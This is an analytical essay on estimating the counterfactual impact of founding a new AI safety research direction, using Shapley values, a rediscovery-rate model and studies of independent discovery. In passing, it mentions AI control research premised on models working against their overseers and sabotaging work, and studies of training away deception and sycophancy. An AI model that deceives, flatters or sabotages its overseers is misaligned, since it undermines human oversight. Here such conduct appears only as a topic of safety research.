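# Estimating the Counterfactual Impact of Founding a New Research Direction in AI Safety

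## What counterfactual impact means for a new research direction

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. Some train models to follow instructions more reliably. Others study what happens inside neural networks or design tests for dangerous abilities. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in a yearly series, collects about 800 links to papers and posts. On their *Methodology* page, the reviewers count about 70 separate lines of work and estimate that the field is growing by around 20% a year.

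Most people who enter AI safety join an existing line of work, but a few start a new one. How much difference a founder makes depends on what would have happened without them. Nobody can observe that, so any figure for the difference is an estimate. The estimate also depends on what exactly we credit the founder with starting.

A research direction is a question with a characteristic method that several people can work on for years. The reviewers use "research agenda" for much the same thing: an abstraction that covers many papers and organizations, whose parts share methods, aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". In AI control, for example, researchers assume that an advanced model may be working against its overseers, and they look for ways to get useful work from it while preventing sabotage. Another example, emergent misalignment, began with the finding that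 further training on one narrow antisocial task can make a model harmful in many unrelated ways. It became a direction once other researchers built on the experiment, and the 2025 review already lists 17 outputs.

The boundaries between research directions are partly a matter of choice. The reviewers split and merged entries while compiling their list, and they regard the taxonomy as specific to one year. This affects claims about impact, because describing a direction narrowly makes its founder look indispensable. For example, somebody would surely have studied how neural networks change as they train, even if nobody else would have applied one particular branch of mathematics to the problem in 2023. Estimating impact fairly means describing the direction at the level at which its results are useful, and including anyone who would have reached similar results by another route.

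### Idea, group and organization

Starting a research direction can mean having the idea, building a group of people who pursue it, or founding an organization to work on it. One person may do all three, but often different people do them in different years.

Founding a research organization may have a different counterfactual impact from founding the direction it works on, as the example of Timaeus shows. *Announcing Timaeus* (Van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced this small organization on 22 October 2023, with a grant of $142,000. It credits Sumio Watanabe with founding singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, with establishing the research agenda to which Timaeus would contribute. Timaeus was never the only group working on the direction.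 *Timaeus's First Four Months* lists work by Timaeus staff alongside work by a Melbourne group and by independent researchers. Much of that work might have gone on without Timaeus, though with less money and fewer people, whereas there might have been no agenda for an organization to take up if Murfet had not established one.

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began as an evaluations project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Paul Christiano founded in April 2021. ARC focused on theory and had two research staff in early 2022, according to its *ARC is hiring!*. Beth Barnes ran the evaluations project with what an old METR page describes as a small team of employees and contractors. The team announced its plan to leave ARC on 19 September 2023 and took the name METR on 4 December, according to METR's *Updates* page. In August 2026 METR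 reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. Whether a project inside ARC could have raised that much matters for estimating the impact of founding the organization, but not the impact of the idea, which the team was already pursuing at ARC.

A direction can also develop inside an existing company. Much of the early work on training language models from human feedback took place at OpenAI, where Christiano worked before founding ARC. A new organization can also take up an existing direction. Apollo Research (2023) launched with plans for new tests of deception in AI models, but part of its interpretability work continued an existing approach to superposition, the way neural networks store several concepts in the same neurons.

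A new idea does not always attract a group of researchers, which is a reason to estimate the impact of building a group separately from the impact of the idea. In *Theory Groups and the Study of Language in North America*, Murray (1994) tested a theory of how scientific groups form against the history of linguistics, with cases ranging from isolated scholars to groups that dominated entire disciplines. Groups formed around some leading theorists and failed to form around others. The cases do not provide a rate that can be applied to AI safety.

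### The world without the founder

Counterfactual impact is the value of the world in which someone takes an action minus the value of the world in which they do not. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes the formula for a person or organization:

Counterfactual impact = Value(world with the agent) − Value(world without the agent)

The version that compares actions is more useful to someone choosing what to do. A founder who decides against founding still exists and does other work, as do the people they would have recruited, and funders still spend their money on something. Sempere gives an example from charity. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends $1 million on bed nets, and its commitment draws in $400,000 from the Gates Foundation, which would otherwise have spent the money on something half as valuable. AMF's counterfactual impact is then worth $1 million + $400,000 − $200,000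 = $1.2 million. A founder who hires ten researchers away from other safety work can likewise count only the improvement over what those ten would have done.

When applied to jobs, the same reasoning is called replaceability. In an example on the EA Forum, a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has saved fewer than 100 lives if another surgeon would have taken the post.

The difference can also be negative. The founders of Timaeus warned in their announcement that progress in their research might speed up AI capabilities. A full estimate of their impact would subtract that harm.

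People often dismiss a claim of impact with the remark that "it would have happened anyway". For a research direction, that remark runs together four questions:

1. Whether anyone else would have started the direction at all, early enough for it to matter.
2. When they would have started. This depends on the rediscovery rate, the chance per year that someone else would independently start the direction, given that nobody has yet.
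3. In what form the work would have appeared: with which method, at what scale and quality, and aimed at which problem.
4. With what effect on use, meaning whether AI companies or regulators would have adopted the results to the same extent.

Founding a research direction can have counterfactual impact even if others would eventually have done the work, because it can change when the work happens and which problems it addresses. For example, people often argue that outside interpretability research mattered little because customers dislike black boxes, so AI companies would have had commercial reasons to study the insides of their models even without a safety movement. Even if they are right, a company that wants to reassure customers might start five years later, and might pay for tools that explain single outputs while neglecting the detection of deception. The Timaeus founders reasoned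 similarly about their outreach to academics. They assumed that many scientists would become interested in alignment, and saw the open questions as when those scientists would start to contribute and what they would work on.

Industrial research offers some evidence of how far the answers can diverge. An Austrian public fund subsidizes companies' research projects, and a 2003 survey asked its applicants what they had done after a rejection. Falk (2004), in *Behavioural Additionality Effects of R&D-Subsidies*, analysed the replies. Of 421 firms with at least one rejection, 31% had cancelled the project, 22% had carried it out unchanged, and 47% had carried out a revised version. Among the firms that revised their project:

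| Change after the rejection | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Started later | 43% |
| Took longer | 61% |
| Reduced the scale | 60% |
| Lowered the technical demands | 40% |
| Had usable results later | 64% |

For nearly half of the firms, then, "it would have happened anyway" is true but leaves out most of what the subsidy would have changed. The percentages do not apply to new research directions, because these firms already had their idea and lost only a grant.

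Falk also compared these replies with the guesses of firms that had never faced a rejection. Of these firms, 28% expected to cancel and 15% expected to go ahead unchanged. Falk warns that firms may answer such hypothetical questions strategically because they benefit from continued support. The two groups may also differ in other ways. Still, the gap between their answers is a reason for caution when founders and their funders describe what would have happened without them.

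### Credit for a result and the value of a choice

Counterfactual impact is the difference a choice makes. A funder looking back at a success may instead want to divide the credit among its contributors. A contributor's share of the credit differs from their counterfactual impact whenever more than one person could have produced the result, or more than one was needed to produce it.

Suppose a research direction is worth 1 and has two possible founders, A and B. If either could start it alone, B would start it without A, so A's counterfactual impact is 0, and so is B's. Sempere gives the example of calculus, which Leibniz would have invented without Newton and Newton without Leibniz, so by this measure neither had any impact. If the direction instead needs both founders, say a theorist and an engineer, it would not start if either were missing, so each has a counterfactual impact of 1. A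 funder who adds up their honest reports would get 2, even though the direction is worth only 1.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives participants shares of credit that always sum to the total. Each participant's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. If either of two founders is enough to start the direction, the first to join adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each founder's share is 1/2. If the direction needs both, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each share is again 1/2.

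| | Counterfactual impact of each | Sum | Shapley value of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either founder would have sufficed | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| The direction needed both | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In general, for n participants, let v(S) be the value that a subset S of them would produce alone. The Shapley value of participant i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

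where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not include i. The second bracket is a counterfactual difference, and the first is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. No other rule meets four conditions at once: the values add up to the total, participants who contribute equally receive equal values, a participant who never adds anything receives zero, and the values for two separate projects add up when one considers the projects together.

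The rule gives a good deal of credit to whoever creates a position that many could fill. Suppose an organization has a post worth 100 and three qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organization's counterfactual impact is 100 and each applicant's is 0. The Shapley values are 75 for the organization and 8.33 for each applicant. With n applicants the organization's share is n/(n + 1). (For seven applicants Sempere gives 85.71, which is the figure for six; seven gives 87.5.)

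Sempere goes further and recommends using the Shapley value to decide what to do. For example, twenty people might each choose between a joint project worth 100, which fails if any of them stays away, and a project of their own worth 10. Everyone in the joint project has a counterfactual impact of 100, so if they all maximize counterfactual impact, they all join and produce 100 in total when they could have produced 200 separately. Each person's Shapley value is 5 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so maximizing Shapley value would lead them to choose the separate projects.

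This argument is sound for people who decide together, but weaker for one person deciding after the others have made up their minds. Once nineteen people have committed to the joint project, the twentieth should join, because leaving would destroy 100 to gain 10. With two founders, dividing the credit can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose B will start the direction whatever happens, and A can either start it too or do another project, worth 0.3, that nobody else would do. The world gets 1 if A joins B and 1.3 if A does the other project. If A compares a half share of the direction, 0.5, with 0.3, A will join B and choose the worse outcome. Treating B's decision as fixed corrects this error. A is then the only agent, and, as Sempere notes, the Shapley value for a single agent is the same as counterfactual impact.

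In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued against counting one's share of a joint result. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) restates the argument with two people whose acts together save two lives. Neither act alone would have saved anyone, and each person would have acted regardless of the other. Each should count two lives, because two people die if either doesn't act. Parfit also held that the effects of a set of acts can matter. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, discusses his cases of overdetermined harm, in which several people each do enough to cause the harm. Considering acts as a set also helps with the two founders. Together, A and B make a difference, and the best joint plan is for one to start the direction while the other does something else.

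Shapley values also depend on whom one counts as a participant. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity's reminders lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated through a government programme. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's value is 250,000 vaccinations. If one counts the same government as ten bodies, all of them necessary, the charity's value drops to about 45,000. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere 2020) outlines an impossibility theorem, similar to Arrow's theorem on voting, by which every rule for dividing up value has some unsatisfactory feature. A funder can reasonably use Shapley values to avoid paying twice for the same result, but a person deciding whether to start a direction still needs to estimate the counterfactual difference.

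That difference is rarely exactly 0 or 1, because it is rarely certain whether B will act. If B would start the direction with probability q, A's expected counterfactual impact from starting it is 1 − q, and A should prefer the other project, worth 0.3, whenever q is above 0.7. If B would do something else useful on seeing the direction taken, that gain also counts toward A's impact. The calculation goes wrong if A and B both wait because each assumes the other will start. A therefore has to base q on what B is actually doing, and ideally ask B. Even a well-founded q leaves out timing, so A's estimated impact is the same whether B would have started next month or in ten years.

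## Measuring impact as time brought forward

The impact of founding a research direction can be measured by how much earlier the work begins. If someone starts a direction today that another person would have started four years later, the world gets four extra years of that work. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group guide to the last chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes a similar view of intellectual discoveries in general, that each one makes information available earlier. Bostrom argues that an earlier answer is worth little for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, which people or machines will probably be better equipped to answer later. An earlier answer to a question about AI safety can be worth a great deal, depending on how long others would have taken to find it and how long it stays useful.

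### Deriving the formula

Suppose a founder starts a direction at time 0, and that without the founder somebody else would have started it X years later. Nobody knows X, so we treat it as random. The simplest assumption is a constant rediscovery rate λ, which means that if nobody else has started the direction by the beginning of a given month, the chance that somebody does so during that month is always the same. Suppose also that work on the direction stops affecting the outcome at a deadline T years from now.

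If X is less than T, the founder brings the direction forward by X years. If X is more than T, the rival would have come too late to matter, and the founder adds all T years. The time brought forward is therefore the smaller of X and T, written min(X, T).

To find its average, take any moment t before the deadline. The founder is still ahead at that moment only if nobody else would have started by then. Divide the time up to t into n short steps. The chance that nobody starts during one step is about 1 − λt/n, so the chance that nobody starts during any of them is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as the steps get shorter. Adding up this chance over every moment until the deadline gives the expected time brought forward:

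E[min(X, T)] = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

If one more year of the direction is worth v, then

Expected impact = v × (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

The formula gives nearly the full T years when rediscovery is very unlikely, and about 1/λ, the average wait for a rival, when the deadline is very far off.

An obscure idea might have λ = 0.03, which means a 3% chance that someone else starts on it within a year and an average wait of 33 years. An obvious idea might have λ = 0.5, which means a 39% chance within a year and an average wait of two years.

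| Deadline | Obscure idea (λ = 0.03) | Obvious idea (λ = 0.5) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 10 years | 8.6 years | 2.0 years | 4.3 |
| T = 3 years | 2.9 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 |

A short deadline narrows the gap because it cuts off most of the head start that an obscure idea would otherwise give. For the obvious idea to be a founder's better choice, it must be worth more than 4.3 times as much per year if ten years remain, but only more than 1.8 times as much if three years remain. Founders who expect a short deadline therefore have less reason to avoid topics that others will soon reach.

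Errors in λ also matter less when the deadline is short, which helps because the history of science gives only rough values for λ. If the obscure idea's true rate is 0.1, the estimate falls from 8.6 to 6.3 years with T = 10, but only from 2.9 to 2.6 years with T = 3.

The calculation so far assumes that the founder succeeds. If the direction may fail to attract anyone, the expected benefit is the result multiplied by the chance of success, and the estimate of λ should include only rivals who would have succeeded. The founder's net impact is this benefit minus the value of whatever they would have done instead.

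### Setting the deadline

People who estimate the value of a career in AI safety often stop counting when AI reaches human level, because they expect AI will then either solve the remaining problems or make them impossible for anyone to solve. A particular research direction can have an earlier deadline. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools for collective decision-making now, so that they are in wide use by the time AI starts to drive very rapid progress. For research on such tools, T ends when that progress begins, even if human researchers keep working for years afterwards.

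Work on checking AI-written safety research also has an early deadline. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps produce the evidence that the next generation is safe. It argues that this evidence could contain serious errors that nobody notices, even if the systems are not trying to sabotage it. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but here a company might deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. Better ways of checking the evidence therefore have to arrive before the company relies on it.

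Some forecasts put deadlines of this kind very close. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that its model Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. With T = 1, the obscure idea brings the direction forward by 1.0 year and the obvious one by 0.8, so originality makes little difference.

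It is better to calculate the result for each possible deadline and average the results than to rely on a single date. If T = 1 and T = 5 are equally likely, the average deadline is three years, but the estimate for the obvious idea is 1.3 years brought forward, compared with 1.6 if T = 3 were certain. Later years add less to the estimate because a rival has probably started by then.

It is also easy to count automation twice. If T marks the date when AI systems take over the research and human contributions stop mattering, λ should not also rise after that date. If human-started directions will still matter after AI systems join the research, T should be later and λ should rise.

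### Adoption lags and faster rivals

Most safety research affects the outcome only once a company or regulator uses it. Suppose this takes L years, whoever starts the direction. The founder's work comes into use at time L, and the rival's would have come into use at X + L. The founder is still X years ahead, but only T − L years of possible use remain before the deadline, so T − L replaces T:

Expected time brought forward = (1 − e^(−λ(T − L))) / λ

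With T = 3 and L = 1.5, the obscure idea has an impact of 1.5 years and the obvious idea 1.1. If the lag is longer than the time until the deadline, the impact is zero, however original the idea. Someone who gives even odds to T = 1 and T = 5 and expects a lag of 1.5 years can ignore the early deadline when choosing a direction, because the work would not be ready in time.

An outside founder may also have a rival inside an AI company, whose colleagues train the models and can try a new method at once. Call the rival's shorter lag M. The founder gains nothing if the company's team would have started within the first L − M years, because the company would then be using its own version before the founder's was ready. The chance that the team would not have started by then is e^(−λ(L − M)). Because λ is constant, the remaining calculation is the same as before:

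Expected time brought forward = e^(−λ(L − M)) × (1 − e^(−λ(T − L))) / λ

Suppose T = 3, the founder's lag is 1.5 years and the company team's lag is half a year. The expected impact of the obscure idea is still 1.4 years, but that of the obvious one drops from 1.1 to 0.6 years. An outside founder who picks a problem that companies are likely to work on soon therefore loses nearly half of the expected impact because of the difference in lags.

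This calculation assumes that the company's team starts whether or not the founder does. The team might instead decide that outsiders have the topic covered and wait for their version, so even a good outside project can delay use. In that case, if λ = 1 and the lags are the same as before, the founder's decision to start delays use by about a month on average. Asking the company about its plans, or working with its team, reduces this risk.

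### When AI systems do more of the research

A constant λ is a poor assumption if AI systems are about to do much more research. If the rate changes over time, the chance that nobody else has started by time t becomes exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds), and the expected time brought forward is still the integral of that chance from 0 to the deadline.

Suppose λ stays at 0.03 for one year and then jumps to 1, because AI systems can propose and pursue directions themselves. With T = 3, the first year contributes 0.99 years. There is a 97% chance that nobody has started by then, so the remaining two years contribute 0.97 × (1 − e^(−2)) = 0.84 years. The total falls from 2.9 to 1.8 years. With T = 10, it falls further, from 8.6 to 2.0 years, because the jump removes most of the head start after the first year.

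In this example λ rises 33-fold. The best evidence of how far AI has already sped up research comes from Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks that METR staff spent at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. It concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

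Researchers disagree about AI's share of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but companies also use compute to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done with AI would also buy more compute to test their ideas. After accounting for growth in compute for experiments, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

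Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress may imply a much larger speed-up for individual researchers. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find and arrives at about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic employees informally report about twelve times.

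Neither the doubling nor the tenfold figure measures how often people start new safety directions. Still, we can see what would happen if λ rose by the same factors from today, with T = 3 and no adoption lag:

| Rediscovery rate | Obscure idea (λ = 0.03 today) | Obvious idea (λ = 0.5 today) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.9 years | 1.6 years |
| Doubles | 2.7 years | 1.0 year |
| Rises tenfold | 2.0 years | 0.2 years |

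A founder with an obvious idea loses most of the head start if λ rises tenfold, while one with an obscure idea keeps two thirds of it. Even the speed-up in labor that Cotra estimates would not raise λ from 0.03 to 1. That would take AI systems that are good at finding new questions, and METR's figure provides little evidence about that ability. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers.

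### Solving a stated problem and choosing a new one

AI systems can already do some alignment research well when people state the problem and supply a way to score the answer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to reduce, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score on several benchmarks. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method.

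Human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the best automated method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and each agent result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150, so a company could afford to run many agents.

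Chen and colleagues also gave some agents a human idea to start from, which they call a research direction, but these agents did no better than agents that chose their own starting point. Each direction was a method for reducing a failure that people had already named, on benchmarks they had already chosen. The result therefore doesn't show whether agents would have thought of the failure themselves. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has nothing to optimize against when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

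*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) comes closer to testing the choice of a question. Six frontier models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small experiments inspired by them, 415 in all. Another AI system ran nearly all of the experiments, and AI reviewers judged the results. The reviewers classed 66% as building on the paper, 24% as checking one of its claims, and only 5% as opening a direction that the paper had merely suggested. Of all the proposals, 44% matched follow-ups that AI models listed as obvious after reading the paper alone.

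The agents also tended to have the same ideas. For one of the seven papers, the four larger models all wrote the same experiment first, both alone and in teams. Chen and colleagues saw similar convergence on training methods, as 98% of those for reducing sycophancy used one approach from the existing literature. A thousand copies of a model are therefore equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent rivals. They raise λ sharply for ideas that follow easily from published work, but much less for other ideas.

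A short deadline narrows the gap in impact between the obvious idea and the obscure one, but uneven automation can widen it again, which matters to a founder choosing between them. Suppose AI raises λ tenfold for the obvious idea but only doubles it for the obscure one. With T = 3, founding the obvious direction brings it forward by 0.2 years, while founding the obscure one brings it forward by 2.7, nearly fourteen times as much.

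The limits on agents' originality may not last. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed 17 of the 19 experiments that Kanke's reviewers classed as opening a new direction, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 proposed none. These large differences between models released close together suggest that the next models could be much better at proposing new directions. Requiring novelty also helps. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as sufficiently novel, the winning methods scored higher for novelty than the human ideas did.

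*IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark that compares agents' proposals with the research that human communities went on to publish, finds a different weakness. The proposals overlapped with much of a community's literature and directions but seldom included the concrete approaches it pursued. These results suggest that agents can identify what to work on but struggle with how to do it. However, an agent that can match the directions of an active community may not be able to start a new direction. Because a research direction includes a characteristic method, an agent that finds the question without the method would only partly replace a founder.

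Two other experiments suggest that people still choose the research area. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), people set the area in a sentence or two, and agents then wrote five papers on questions they had formulated themselves. The questions clustered where data were openly available. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents and people creating benchmarks together and found that people were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. The same seems true inside the companies. According to Kanke, a METR risk assessment covering four frontier labs found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas.

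There is also reason to expect agents to improve more slowly at choosing research questions than at answering them. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research among the tasks for which human judgment is systematically flawed. Developers can use benchmark scores to train an agent to solve problems, but to train it to choose directions, they have only the opinions of people who often choose badly. Over the next year or two, λ should therefore rise most for directions that offer a better method for a known problem. A founder who defines a new problem and builds a benchmark for it is harder to replace. Automation may also increase that founder's impact, because agents can start improving on the benchmark within hours of its creation, which raises v.

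### Where the model breaks

The formula gives every year before the deadline the same value. If the value changes over time, the constant v becomes v(t) and moves inside the integral:

Expected impact = ∫₀ᵀ v(t) e^(−λt) dt

In the extreme case, a method matters only if it exists on one particular date, such as the day a company decides whether to deploy a dangerous model. The founder's impact is then the whole value of having the method, multiplied by e^(−λT), the chance that nobody else would have started in time. With T = 3, this chance is 0.91 for the obscure idea and 0.22 for the obvious one. That makes the obscure idea about four times as good as the obvious one, compared with 1.8 times when every year counts equally. Anyone applying the formula therefore has to decide whether the direction does good steadily or all at once.

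The rival's version may also be better or worse than the founder's. Write B for the expected time brought forward and suppose that the rival's version would be worth r times as much per year. If the founder's version stays in use until the deadline, then

Expected impact = v × [T − r(T − B)]

With r = 1, this is the original formula. For the obvious idea with T = 3, a rival version half as good (r = 0.5) raises the founder's impact from 1.6 to 2.3 years' worth of value. If the founder's version displaces one that would have been one and a half times as good (r = 1.5), the impact drops to 0.8. Once the displaced version is a little more than twice as good, founding the direction does harm. This case matters for people who rush to be first, because a hurried start can leave the field with a worse method than it would have had a year later.

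Displacement of this kind is likely wherever early choices persist. The first group to work on a problem often picks its vocabulary and benchmarks, and later researchers keep them because switching takes effort. Bostrom's chapter makes the related point that it is valuable to shape the culture of AI risk research while the field grows. AI agents that do research may make early choices even more persistent. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on sycophancy, they returned in nearly every attempt to an approach that builds on a method human researchers published in 2023. In such cases the founder's influence, good or bad, continues after the date when a rival would have appeared, and the formula with r = 1 omits this later influence.

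Finally, a direction may itself be harmful. If v is negative, bringing the direction forward makes things worse, and the most obscure harmful ideas do the most damage because nobody else would have had them soon. A useful direction can also do harm by speeding up AI development, as the founders of Timaeus feared theirs might, which brings the deadline closer for everybody. Suppose that each of the roughly 70 existing lines of AI safety work is worth as much per year as the new direction. With T = 3, the obvious idea adds 1.6 years of one line of work. Bringing the deadline eight days closer would cancel that gain, because the 70 existing lines would together lose about as much work. For the obscure idea, the break-even point is about fifteen days.

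## What rates of independent discovery show

To calculate the time brought forward, a founder needs a value for λ, the rate at which somebody else would start the same direction. Nobody has measured this rate for research directions, but researchers have studied a similar one, the rate at which scientists independently make the same discovery. The sociologist Robert Merton called such discoveries multiples. A singleton is a discovery that only one person or team is known to have made.

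### Why lists of multiples do not give a rate

Many famous discoveries are multiples, meaning that more than one person made them independently. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for telephone patents at almost the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 such cases, and in 1961 Merton assembled 264. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes the hypothesis he drew from them, that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples. On this view, singletons, or discoveries made only once, are the cases that need a special explanation. Part of his evidence came from Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many discoveries unpublished. Other scientists later made the same discoveries independently.

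As Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, a long list of multiples, or discoveries made independently more than once, shows that independent discovery is possible but not how common it is. To get a rate, we need to divide the number of multiples by the number of all comparable discoveries, and the lists leave out those made only once. A hundred and fifty multiples would be half of 300 discoveries but only 0.15% of 100,000.

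The lists also leave out everyone who tried and failed. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, notes that historians usually know which scientists solved a problem but not how many others were working on it. They therefore cannot tell how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely within a given number of years. Merton warns that if funders avoid duplication by supporting only one team per problem, a discovery may become "anything but inevitable". λ therefore rises and falls with the number of capable people working in the area, rather than being a fixed property of an idea.

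The lists also mix short gaps with long ones. Bell and Gray were hours apart. The 1922 list also includes Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity, which he presented to a local scientific society in 1865 and three botanists rediscovered in 1900. Each case counts as one multiple, so the count doesn't distinguish a founder who was 35 years ahead from one whose lead of a few hours gained the world almost nothing.

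### Five attempts at a rate

Clancy's review covers several studies that start from a whole population of papers, projects or patents. *Competition in Science* (Hagstrom, 1974) reports the oldest, a 1966 survey of 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of these, 63% said that somebody else had published their result first at least once in their careers, and 16% said it had happened more than once. When Hagstrom asked how much they worried about this in their current research, 1.2% replied that it had already happened. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. This is consistent with the 63% career figure, because a scientist who runs a 2.5% risk on every project has a 63% chance of being beaten to publication at least once in about 40 projects.

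Survey answers depend on what each scientist regards as the same result. Structural biology allows a stricter comparison. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each finished structure in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank. Rivals can't see a deposit until it is released around the date of publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, could therefore identify teams that had finished the same or a very similar structure without knowing of each other's work, even if one of them never published. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. After a team made its deposit, the chance that a rival's structure would come out first was 2.9%.

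Scientists greatly overestimate the risk of losing a race to publish. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project, and the average guess was a 27% chance of being beaten to publication. The actual figure was 8.1% for comparable projects, those in which a competing team published in one of three top journals. Part of the gap may arise because scientists also worry about work that overlaps with theirs in concept but concerns a different protein. Founders who feel rivals close behind may be making the same mistake, so their impression is poor evidence for a high λ.

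Painter and colleagues looked for new concepts in evolutionary medicine, a field that often borrows ideas from other disciplines. They compiled the technical terms used in papers up to 2006, then tracked new ones from 2007 to 2011. Of the 3,488 new terms that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Some of these terms probably came from two papers by the same author, and Clancy considers a rate of 2–3% more plausible.

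Bikard searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for "twin" papers, assuming that two papers report the same discovery if other authors repeatedly cite them side by side in the same parentheses. The search found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers, or about 0.04%. But it could detect a pair only if each paper had at least five citations and at least three papers citing both were available in full text. The rate would be about 0.4% if one in ten PubMed papers met these conditions, and 3.7% if one in a hundred did. Bikard's collection is therefore useful for studying twins but not for estimating how common they are.

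The lowest rate comes from US patents. Until 2013, the US patent office awarded a patent to the first inventor, even if somebody else applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the office opened a procedure called an interference. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds counted 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Inventors filed about 6.3 million successful applications over a comparable period, so even if every decision involved a true independent discovery, the rate was only about 0.02%.

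| Study | What counts as a multiple | Rate | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | A scientist reports that somebody else published first | About 2.5% of projects | One project |
| Hill and Stein | A rival's structure comes out first | 2.9% of deposits | Usually 2–6 months |
| Painter and colleagues | Two papers introduce the same term | 5.6% of terms, probably too high | One calendar year |
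| Bikard | Other authors cite two papers side by side | 0.04% of papers, certainly too low | Not fixed |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | Two applicants dispute a patent | 0.02% of patents | Not fixed |

The highest rate is nearly 300 times the lowest, mostly because the studies use different tests for whether two pieces of work are the same. The count of patent interferences also leaves out rivals who never applied for a patent. For a founder, the studies of papers and projects are more informative than this count.

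### From a share to a yearly rate

Clancy converts these figures into the chance that nobody else finds an idea if its discoverer drops it. Suppose a project takes a year and somebody else publishes the same idea in that year with probability p. If p stays constant, the chance that nobody has published the idea after n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2–3%, that chance is 54–67% after 20 years. If the project takes two years and the same 2–3% risk is spread over both, the chance rises to 74–82%.

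Clancy also estimates the rate of reinvention from rejected patent applications. Of 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007, about 14% later served as grounds for rejecting another application as not new. Clancy estimates that at most 57% of these rejections were serious enough to block the application. This implies that at most 8% of patents were reinvented in a decade, or about 0.8% a year. He puts little weight on this figure because it includes people who copied an invention and excludes those who searched the records and gave up.

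The 2.9% protein figure is the risk over a few months, not a year, so it needs a different conversion. A 2.9% risk over six months corresponds to an annual rate of λ = 0.06, and the same risk over two months to λ = 0.18. At these rates, the chance that nobody finds the structure in 20 years is between 3% and 31%, far below Clancy's range.

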